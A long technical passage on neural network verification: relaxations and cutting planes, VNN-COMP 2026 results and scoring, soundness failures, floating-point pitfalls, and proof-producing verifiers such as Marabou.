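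| Training | Permitted change | Shown unsafe | Not proved safe: mixed-integer solver | Triangle programs | Fast backward bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attack examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attack examples, the exact triangle programs reduced the share of images left unproved by about 10 percentage points compared with fast bounds. The mixed-integer solver, which can split, reduced it by another 27 points with a one-hour limit. Only 16.25% of the images had known failures, so most of the images that the triangle programs could not prove safe were missed because of the relaxation or remain unresolved.

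Training can make the limit less important. The training objective for the network in the last row included a relaxed bound, and the triangle programs came within 3 points of that network's true robust error. However, at a larger permitted change of 0.3, the same kind of training produced a network that misclassified 39% of unaltered images.

Splits overcome the limit because each subquery has narrower bounds and fewer unstable ReLUs. In the small network, one split lowered the bound from 0.75 to 0.5.

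### Removing a spurious candidate without a split

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every true solution satisfies but the current spurious candidate does not. The small network has a useful one:

3a − 2b ≤ x + 1

The inequality holds at x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. Between these points a and b change linearly, so the inequality holds everywhere in the region. The spurious candidate x = 0.5, a = 0.75, b = 0 violates it, because the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1.5. With this cut added to the triangles, the largest possible y is 0.5, so the query y ≥ 0.6 is UNSAT without a split. The limit on single-neuron relaxations does not apply, because the cut links two neurons.

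A better relaxation is also possible for one neuron if it receives several inputs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest one for a neuron whose inputs each have a known range. Take h = ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q range from 0 to 1. The triangle considers only the sum of the inputs and gives h ≤ (p + q)/2, so at p = 1 and q = 0 it allows h = 0.5. The true output there is 0. The tighter relaxation requires h ≤ p and h ≤ q, which forces h to be 0 at that point. (It would not help with the small network, where each neuron has only one input.)

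The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but a verifier needs only a few of them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way to identify the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their method OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves the program again, for three rounds. A faster version, FastC2V, uses the new inequalities in a backward pass. They tested both on the first 1,000 images of a digit test set, leaving out those that the network misclassified:

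| Method | 6 layers of 100: proved | Seconds per image | 9 layers of 200: proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward bounds (DeepPoly) | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 5.6 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 57.2 |
| Triangle programs | 201 | 50.5 | 307 | 2,824.7 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 | 528 | 3,450.7 |

FastC2V proved more images safe than the triangle programs did, in a small fraction of the time, so a fast method can exceed the limit. kPoly, an earlier method that relaxes groups of neurons together, proved 441 and 506 images safe on the same two networks. An attack found no counterexample for 842 images on the smaller network and 911 on the larger one, so even the best method left about 400 images undecided on each.

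Such relaxations can also reduce the number of splits that a complete verifier needs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) combines constraints on groups of neurons with ReLU splits. α,β-CROWN uses a method called GCP-CROWN to add cuts to the backward pass, with a multiplier for each cut, much as β-CROWN does for splits.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, a method that obtains cuts from subqueries the verifier has already refuted. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, write the cut in terms of the on-off variables from the mixed-integer encoding. If the refuted subquery had k ReLUs fixed as active and some others fixed as inactive, the cut is:

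(sum of d over the active ReLUs) − (sum of d over the inactive ReLUs) ≤ k − 1

Only the refuted combination of phases violates this inequality when every d is 0 or 1. For the small network and the query y ≥ 0.6, refuting the case in which a is inactive gives −d ≤ −1 for neuron a, so d must be 1. The spurious candidate has d = 0.75, and the cut removes it. BICCOS also scores the influence of each neuron in order to strengthen its cuts, and runs several search trees to find more of them. It can generate hundreds of useful cuts during a search, including on large networks that earlier cutting-plane methods could not handle. (Other verifiers reuse refuted cases as logical clauses.)

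### The same function with more unstable ReLUs

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) also suggests that the number of unstable ReLUs matters more for verification than network size. But comparing two different networks cannot isolate this effect, because they also compute different functions.

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, found a way to keep the function fixed. Their tool, ReluSplitter, replaces a stable neuron with unstable ones that together give the same output. The small network shows the effect if x ranges only from 0 to 1. Neuron a is then always active, and the triangle relaxation proves y ≤ 0.5 without a split. The tool could replace a with three neurons:

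- a₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- a₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x)
- a = ReLU(a₁ − a₂ + 0.5)

If x is above 0.5, the last line gives (x − 0.5) + 0.5 = x. If x is below 0.5, it gives −(0.5 − x) + 0.5 = x. The function is unchanged, but a₁ and a₂ are both unstable. At x = 0.5, the triangle for a₁ allows 0.25, although the true value is 0. This raises the bound on y from 0.5 to 0.75, so a verifier that relies on these triangles now needs a split to refute y ≥ 0.6.

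In general, ReluSplitter picks an offset t between the bounds of the neuron's input z. One new neuron receives a positive multiple of z − t, another a negative multiple, and a third undoes the scaling and adds t back. Li and Nguyen prove that the output stays the same for every input, so the correct answer to the query cannot change.

The rewritten network is also larger, and size alone could slow a verifier down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a second version of each network with the same number of added neurons but without the added instability. They started from queries that each verifier could solve within one or two minutes, and allowed three times as long for the new versions. The table shows the extra time due to instability, after subtracting the effect of size, as a multiple of the original running time. A value of 1 means instability added as much time as the original query took.

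| Networks | Verifier | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | α,β-CROWN | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Aircraft | Marabou | 0.32 | 1.59 | 55.40 |
| Aircraft | NeuralSAT | 0.09 | 0.72 | 5.62 |
| Aircraft | nnenum | 0.04 | 0.31 | 3.74 |
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 0.02 | 11.54 | 148.69 |
| Digits | Marabou | 0.73 | 5.82 | 19.26 |
| Digits | NeuralSAT | 0.25 | 5.28 | 65.04 |
| Digits | nnenum | 3.01 | 5.91 | 52.93 |
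| Photographs (Oval21) | α,β-CROWN | 0.79 | 1.86 | 24.87 |
| Photographs (Oval21) | NeuralSAT | 1.49 | 8.72 | 44.45 |
| Photographs (SRI ResNet) | α,β-CROWN | 0.00 | 3.17 | 185.25 |
| Photographs (SRI ResNet) | NeuralSAT | 0.68 | 3.87 | 78.37 |

The means are far above the medians because a few queries became much slower while many barely changed. Li and Nguyen attribute the low medians to very easy queries, on which a verifier spends most of its time starting up and loading files. The time limit also hides some of the effect. When Li and Nguyen allowed 20 minutes for each of 55 rewritten photograph queries that had timed out, the verifiers solved only 7.

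*A Unified View* had suggested that the difficulty comes from the property itself, because the running times of all its methods rose with the same factors. ReluSplitter can increase running time more than a hundredfold without changing the function or the property, so running time also depends on how the network represents the function. Li and Nguyen do not report SAT and UNSAT answers separately, so their figures are only indirect evidence about proofs. ReluSplitter does affect proofs more directly than searches for counterexamples, because a verifier that finds a counterexample by an attack may never compute a bound.

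Features of the representation other than instability also affect running time. On the SRI ResNet networks, the size-matched versions alone increased α,β-CROWN's running time by about three times the original on average. For the digit networks, Marabou was faster on the size-matched versions than on the originals.

### Proofs and counterexamples in 2026

Davis and Wu report SAT and UNSAT answers separately for recent versions of α,β-CROWN, with BICCOS cuts, and Marabou, which also reuses refuted cases. The figures below are for the two verifiers before Davis and Wu added their own method:

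| Verifier | Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Average seconds | SAT answers | Average seconds | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 5.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 9 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 17.9 | 70 | 0.1 | 35 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 31.0 | 43 | 2.4 | 26 |
| Marabou | Aircraft | 99 | 142.2 | 24 | 53.2 | 40 |
| Marabou | Digits | 102 | 12.8 | 27 | 172.0 | 122 |
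| Marabou | Text classifiers | 242 | 42.5 | 596 | 1.2 | 238 |

On the three image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found every counterexample with an attack before it began branch and bound. It therefore used branch and bound only on queries that ended in a proof or a timeout. On CIFAR CNN-B-Adv, branch and bound averaged about 9,100 subqueries.

On the digit networks, by contrast, Marabou completed proofs faster than it found counterexamples. Proofs took 13 seconds and 16 subqueries on average, while counterexamples took 172 seconds and about 3,000 subqueries. These averages exclude the 122 of 251 digit queries on which it timed out. In most of the proofs it completed, the bounds were sufficient after very few splits.

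## Wrong answers and competition results, 2020 to 2026

Davis and Wu compared proofs and counterexamples for two verifiers. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, runs many more verifiers on the same queries. Its results also include wrong answers. A false UNSAT is more dangerous than a false SAT because an unsafe network then passes as safe.

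### The rules in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the organizers ran them on rented computers of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, each with its own time limit. An extended track had 245 more queries, from benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. Ladner and colleagues list the points for each query:

- 10 for a correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT
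- −150 for a wrong answer
- 0 for "unknown", a crash or a timeout

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. A negative total counts as 0, and tools get no bonus for speed.

For most queries, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If tools disagree, a tool that answered SAT must produce a valid counterexample. Unless a tool does so, an UNSAT answer earns 10 points without proof that it is correct.

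The penalty discourages guessing only if other tools are likely enough to find a counterexample. If a tool answers UNSAT without a proof and another tool refutes it with probability p, the expected score is 10(1 − p) − 150p, which is positive when p is below 1/16, or about 6%. On four of the regular benchmarks (NN4Sys, VGGNet16, ViT and YOLO), no tool found a counterexample. A program that answered UNSAT to all 484 of their queries without analyzing the networks would have received the full score on each benchmark.

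### More counterexamples than proofs for a simple tool

The regular track produced these results:

| Tool | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
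| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 | 665.3 |
| Act | 759 | 799 | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | 0 |

The nine highest-placed tools each found between 898 and 1,182 counterexamples. Their number of proofs (UNSAT answers) varied much more, from 544 to 1,982.

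The contrast is clearest in the results of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers. It first runs a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes an input to bring the output closer to breaking the property. If the attack fails, SuperSimple computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting the query, and answers "unknown" if they are too loose to prove the property. It gave 85% as many correct SAT answers as α,β-CROWN, which adds cuts and branch and bound, but only 27% as many UNSAT answers.

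These percentages depend on the choice of benchmarks. A single benchmark of text classifiers, safeNLP, supplied 662 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 counterexamples, and SuperSimple found all 662 too. SuperSimple also solved nothing on eight of the benchmarks, and the organizers' tables leave out a tool that timed out on every query of a benchmark. Some other tools entered only about half of the benchmarks. Recalculating the percentages from the results for each benchmark gives:

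| Benchmarks included | SuperSimple's SAT answers relative to α,β-CROWN's | UNSAT answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 85% | 27% |
| The 16 on which SuperSimple solved something | 93% | 34% |
| All except safeNLP | 66% | 24% |
| All except CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT | 85% | 34% |

The last row leaves out three image benchmarks whose designers had removed the queries that fast bounds could prove. That left almost nothing SuperSimple could prove, and it proved none of the remaining queries. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers kept some queries with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools. These made up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 queries. For ViT, they also removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample.

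The gap between SAT and UNSAT remains in every row, but it does not show that counterexamples are always easy to find. The SAT totals favor easy ones, because a query counts as SAT only if some tool found a counterexample. If every tool misses an existing counterexample, the query remains unsolved or counts as UNSAT.

### Five percent of queries unresolved after 1,000 seconds

Another benchmark shows the practical effect of unfinished proofs. Kaulen produced six image classifiers with certified training, which makes networks easier to prove robust. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. In the table, the permitted change is the largest change allowed to each pixel, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

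| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

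Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, about 5%. The two networks in the first rows account for 70% of these timeouts. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard one's, but this does not show that it is less robust, because if every query that timed out were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of the queries, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and found counterexamples for 11, which left 22 unsolved. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but completed no proofs.

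### Vibecheck

The tool in second place, vibecheck, was also new. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope optimization with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors.

Vibecheck came second in both the regular and extended tracks, with no penalties in either. It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN in the regular track. The same university's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh, although it ran without a graphics processor and entered far fewer benchmarks.

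This is strong evidence that an AI agent can help build a competitive verifier quickly, but weaker evidence that the verifier is sound. Anyone can check vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks, but its 1,947 UNSAT answers depend on code that, like the code of hand-written verifiers, may contain errors no benchmark has exposed.

Agreement between tools is some evidence that their answer is correct, but weaker evidence if they share code. For example, α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds, so an error in that library could lead both to the same wrong answer.

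### Invalid counterexamples

The error counts combine two different failures. A tool can answer UNSAT when a counterexample exists, or it can answer SAT without giving a valid counterexample. The second failure does not make a verifier unsound, because soundness concerns only UNSAT answers.

Agate, an early version of a new verifier, received 955 of the penalties. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that made counterexamples invalid when the code prepared them for submission. The results fit this explanation. Agate received no credit for SAT answers on any benchmark, even though it ran an attack alongside its search for a proof. On safeNLP, 662 queries are SAT, and Agate received 661 penalties. It probably found many real counterexamples but recorded them incorrectly. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

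For most other tools, the published counts do not distinguish the two failures. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP, and nnenum received 54 of its 58 there. If NeuralSAT's wrong answers had counted as "unknown", it would have gained about 140 points and finished one place higher, ahead of PyRAT.

α,β-CROWN's single penalty was almost certainly for an invalid counterexample. The organizers' table still gives no correct answer for that query. An UNSAT answer would not have been penalized, because no other tool had produced a valid counterexample.

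### UNSAT answers without a proof

Some tools give UNSAT answers that their developers do not regard as proofs. SobolBox treats the network as a black box and runs it on many inputs to search for the highest and lowest outputs. If the outputs it finds stay within the permitted range, it answers UNSAT. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may miss the true extremes.

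The organizers nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 UNSAT answers. Many are surely correct, since sound verifiers reached the same totals on some benchmarks. On TLLVerifyBench, for example, SobolBox and α,β-CROWN each gave 20 correct UNSAT and 12 correct SAT answers. But on a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox received two penalties and was still credited with nine UNSAT answers, one more than any other tool.

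NNV and its successor n2v include a method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An UNSAT answer from such a method would earn the same 10 points as a proof.

The most surprising UNSAT results came from Act, a verifier from the University of New South Wales. It answered UNSAT to all 200 ViT queries, typically in about a second each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them and vibecheck 111. But on CIFAR-100, Act proved only 35 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

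No tool has refuted any of Act's 200 answers, and Act may have a method that works especially well on these networks. But the benchmark's designers removed the images with easy counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Act's result lowered the other tools' scores, because the organizers score each tool against the best result. Without it, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 on ViT instead of 61.5, although the final ranking would have been the same.

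### Formulas with known answers

A benchmark with known answers makes it possible to check a verifier's results instead of trusting them. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each. He translated each formula into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output is at least 1 if every clause is true, and the second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0.

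| Tool | Correct SAT answers | Correct UNSAT answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| Act | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 1 | 42 |

Four tools (Act, NNV, n2v and SobolBox) found at least 49 of the 50 solutions but gave at most one correct UNSAT answer. The queries were split evenly between SAT and UNSAT, and no filter removed the easy ones, so the imbalance comes from the tools. Four other tools solved all 100 queries, so the best verifiers can handle formulas of this size even though the general problem is NP-complete.

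SuperSimple's 31 correct UNSAT answers are harder to explain, because its method should not be able to prove any of them. When every input is 0.5, the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so the first output meets its condition. The real network's second output is positive at this point, but a relaxation of each ReLU separately can't exclude the value 0. The second output is 0 when all inputs are 0 and when all inputs are 1, so the relaxation allows both of these points. Because the relaxation is convex, it also allows the point halfway between them, where every input is 0.5 and the second output is 0. The relaxed query therefore has a solution for every formula, satisfiable or not, and only a split or a constraint that links several neurons could remove it.

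A correct UNSAT answer can therefore come from an incorrect proof, possibly because of rounding. If the first output can never exceed 1, as seems likely from the description, then rounding its upper bound to 0.9999999 would make the query appear unsatisfiable. This error would go unnoticed on an unsatisfiable formula and produce a false UNSAT on a satisfiable one. SuperSimple's 14 errors were all on satisfiable formulas, which fits this explanation, but they could also have been invalid counterexamples.

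### Attacks can hide bugs

A bug in a verifier's bounds may go unnoticed because an attack runs first. In the small network from the first section, y = a − 2b, where a is at most 1 and b lies between 0 and 0.5. A correct upper bound on y uses the lower bound of b, which gives 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. If a programmer used the upper bound of b by mistake, the bound on y would be 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The verifier would then return UNSAT for the query y > 0.4, although the network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5.

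But if the verifier starts with an attack, it will probably find x = 0.5 and correctly answer SAT without computing the faulty bound. The error would show up only on a query whose counterexamples the attack misses.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) provides such queries. Its developers choose the counterexamples first and then train a network with two aims:

- The network must give a wrong prediction on each chosen counterexample.
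- It must give correct and robust predictions on most other inputs, so that attacks do not easily find a counterexample.

The result resembles the narrow spike in the first section that the 21 test points missed. The benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples and 26 networks, including image transformers and networks with curved activation functions. Because the developers know where the counterexamples are, they can show that an UNSAT answer is false even if no tool finds a counterexample. They can also keep the locations secret from the people who build verifiers.

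The 2026 competition used a version with 60 queries on two simple networks:

| Tool | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Here, counterexamples were harder to find than proofs, the reverse of the usual pattern. SuperSimple's attack found none of the counterexamples, but its bounds proved 11 of the 14 properties. α,β-CROWN took under a second for each proof and between 20 and 113 seconds for each counterexample. The difficulty of SAT and UNSAT queries therefore depends on how they were chosen, and designers can make either kind hard.

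The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have helped the team prepare. NeuralSAT's eight errors were all on queries with a counterexample, so they may have been false UNSAT answers, though they could also have been invalid counterexamples. CORA found no counterexamples and received no penalties, so it must have left those queries unanswered, as a sound verifier should when it finds neither a counterexample nor a proof.

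A tool that passes this test may still be unsound, because hidden counterexamples reveal a bug only if it affects the networks and regions in the benchmark. In the 2025 version, every query was SAT, so a tool that only searched for counterexamples and never attempted a proof would have passed.

Act's developers use another check that needs no counterexample. They run the network on sample inputs and compare each neuron's value with the bounds that the verifier computed for it. If a verifier computes an upper bound of 0.4 for neuron a, the input x = 0.5 shows that the bound is wrong, because a is 0.5 there. This check can expose a faulty bound even when the property holds, but it can also miss errors because it only tests samples.

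### Proofs about real numbers

Even a bug-free verifier can give an UNSAT answer that is false for the network as it runs, because most proofs ignore rounding. The common 32-bit floating-point format stores about seven significant decimal digits.

Take a network that computes

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.2 and 1. In real arithmetic, the two large numbers cancel and y = x. The property "y ≥ 0.1" therefore holds, and a verifier that reasons about real numbers will correctly answer UNSAT. But above 16,777,216, the 32-bit format can store only every second whole number. The computer therefore rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216, and the output is 0 for every input in the region. The proof is valid for the mathematical function, but every input breaks the property when the network runs.

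The order of addition also affects the result. A computer that adds x, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 from left to right gets 0, but it gets x if it adds the two large numbers first. Different processors and software libraries may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that such errors can be exploited. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about trained networks, and constructed networks that misled an incomplete verifier. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed networks that a complete verifier wrongly accepted as robust. They showed that an attacker could use the same weakness to hide a backdoor from the verifier. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

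The risk is greater when an attacker chooses the weights, because the attacker can create large rounding errors on purpose, as in the example above. In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually small, so they matter mainly when a property holds with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard's results show that a deliberate search can find such cases in trained networks.

One remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding never makes an interval too narrow. To cover the network's rounding too, it must also widen the intervals to allow for errors that can occur when the network runs. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound for floating-point numbers, but in 2026 they limited this claim to ordinary processors, while many of the fastest verifiers rely on graphics processors.

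VNN-LIB 2.0 explicitly permits real-valued reasoning, so readers cannot assume that a proof is valid for the running network.

### A counterexample on one machine but not another

Rounding also affects the check of a counterexample. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 when checking whether a counterexample met the conditions of the query. The tolerance reduced the number of accepted UNSAT answers for five of the seven tools:

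| Tool | UNSAT accepted without tolerance | With tolerance | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 382 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |

Every tool gained exactly as many errors as it lost UNSAT answers, so a tolerance of one millionth turned 433 accepted UNSAT answers into errors. Some may already have been wrong for the original query, especially those from SobolBox, which does not produce proofs. Others may have been wrong only for the slightly wider query.

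The small network shows how a wider input region can do this. Suppose x may range from −1 to 0.4 and the property is "y ≤ 0.4". The output reaches exactly 0.4 at x = 0.4, so the query y > 0.4 is UNSAT. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 0.40005, where the output is 0.40005. That tool would have refuted the property over the wider region. If another tool had proved the original property, the judges would have to treat the two answers as contradictory.

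In 2026, the organizers therefore stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input in a fixed software environment on an ordinary processor and divided the results into three groups:

| Input | Output | Points for the SAT answer | Refutes other tools' UNSAT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the region | meets the query's conditions exactly | 10 | yes |
| within the region | misses them by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
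| anything else | | −150 | no |

The middle row protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the organizers', and it also lets SAT and UNSAT both earn points on the same query. For the query y > 0.5 on the small network, the input x = 0.5 gives an output of 0.5, which is close enough for a SAT answer to earn 10 points. A tool that correctly answers UNSAT also earns 10 points.

At least one query appears to have earned points for both SAT and UNSAT answers. On a benchmark of 50 queries about an adaptive cruise control system, the organizers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 UNSAT and 16 SAT answers, which covers every query. They also credited vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 SAT answers each, so both tools must have received credit for answering SAT on at least one query where α,β-CROWN received credit for UNSAT. The organizers penalized none of the three tools.

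Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The fixed environment makes the decisions reproducible, but it rounds numbers, so a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid there and invalid elsewhere.

Stricter checks of counterexamples do not confirm an UNSAT answer that nobody challenges. In both 2025 and 2026, the organizers said that in the longer term they aimed to require verifiers to submit proofs of their UNSAT answers.

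## Proofs that a second program can check, 2022 to 2026

If a verifier supplies a proof with its UNSAT answer, a separate program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the verifier. The checker uses ordinary arithmetic to confirm what the verifier found. It doesn't have to choose splits or look for bounds, so it can be much shorter than the verifier. The proofs usually combine a tree that records the case splits with multipliers that show that linear systems have no solution.

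### Farkas' lemma

Some constraints limit a weighted sum of variables to at most a given number. Any solution to a list of such constraints still satisfies them after each is multiplied by zero or a positive number and the results are added together. If all the variables cancel in the total and the number on the right is negative, the total is a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1, so the list has no solution.

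Farkas' lemma supplies the converse, that every linear system without a solution has multipliers that lead to such a contradiction. Let the constraints be Mw ≤ r, where w lists the variables. The system has no solution exactly when some list of multipliers k satisfies k ≥ 0, kM = 0 and kr < 0. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) turns these conditions into a checking program that rejects the multipliers if one is negative, if a variable does not cancel or if the right-hand side is not below zero, and otherwise accepts them.

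For the small network and the query y ≥ 0.6, the multipliers depend on the phase of neuron a:

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier, a active | Multiplier, a inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| y − a + 2b ≤ 0 | y = a − 2b | 1 | 1 |
| a − x ≤ 0 | a = x when a is active | 1 | does not apply |
| a ≤ 0 | a = 0 when a is inactive | does not apply | 1 |
| −b ≤ 0 | b ≥ 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x − b ≤ 0.5 | b ≥ x − 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
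| −y ≤ −0.6 | the query | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 0 ≤ −0.1 | 0 ≤ −0.6 |

Without the query, the constraints add up to the bounds that branch and bound found, which are y ≤ 0.5 in the active phase and y ≤ 0 in the inactive phase. If the query were y ≥ 0.5, which x = 0.5 satisfies, the constraints in the active phase would add up to 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction.

### From multipliers to a proof tree

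Each total assumes one phase of neuron a, so the proof needs both, and a proof tree combines them. The query is at the root, a split on neuron a creates one branch for each phase, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds its multipliers. Neuron b doesn't need a split because b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5 hold in both of its phases. The proof that the small network never reaches 0.6 uses one split and nine nonzero multipliers.

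The checker also has to confirm that the branches cover both phases. If a faulty verifier left out the inactive branch, the multipliers in the active one would still add up correctly, but the proof would ignore every input below 0.

### How Marabou collects the weights

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended the verifier Marabou to write proof trees. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced proofs of its UNSAT answers.

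Marabou, like Reluplex, builds on the simplex method, so it works with equations and with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and its certificates have a slightly different form. A certificate gives each equation a weight, which may be negative because multiplying an equation by a negative number keeps it true. The checker adds the weighted equations to get a single equation with 0 on one side, then uses the bounds to compute the largest value the other side can take. If that value is negative, the equation cannot hold.

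In the inactive case of the small network, the equation 0 = a − 2b − y is enough to rule out a counterexample. Since a is at most 0, b is at least 0 and y is at least 0.6, the right-hand side is at most −0.6 and cannot equal 0.

This form tolerates small errors in the weights. If rounding leaves 0.001x in the total where x should have canceled, the limit rises only from −0.6 to −0.599, because x is at most 1. If the checker's own arithmetic is exact, the proof fails only when these leftover terms use up the whole margin. Gokavarapu's version rejects multipliers unless every variable cancels exactly.

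The solver can collect the weights as it works. Simplex only adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it reaches is a weighted sum of the original ones. Each original equation has its own helper variable, whose coefficient is that equation's weight. In Katz's example from 2018, where y = x − x, the solver failed at the equation e₂ = y − e₁ − e₃. This can be written as e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = y, so the weights are 1, 1 and 1.

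Derived bounds make this harder, because the solver often uses one derived bound to find the next. A run can produce many thousands of them, and many contribute nothing to the final contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste memory. Marabou keeps two lists of weights per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou combines the lists for the bounds it used, adds the weights of the equation it used, and replaces the old list with the result.

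For example, suppose neuron a is active, so that x = y + 2b. The solver derives x ≥ 0.6 from y ≥ 0.6 and b ≥ 0, and then v ≥ 0.1 from v = x − 0.5. The list for v combines the two equations into v = y + 2b − 0.5, which gives v ≥ 0.1 from y ≥ 0.6 and b ≥ 0 without using the bound on x. The memory for these lists depends on the number of variables and equations, but not on how many bounds the solver derives.

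If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, Marabou subtracts one list from the other, and the difference is the certificate for that leaf. Sometimes a split contradicts a bound immediately, for example by setting a neuron to 0 when the query requires at least 0.25. Marabou then only has to record the variable for that leaf.

Each split during the search adds two nodes to the proof tree. Both inherit their parent's bounds and lists, which remain valid because a split only tightens bounds. When the search returns to an earlier point, Marabou restores the bounds that applied there.

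### Bounds that come from a ReLU

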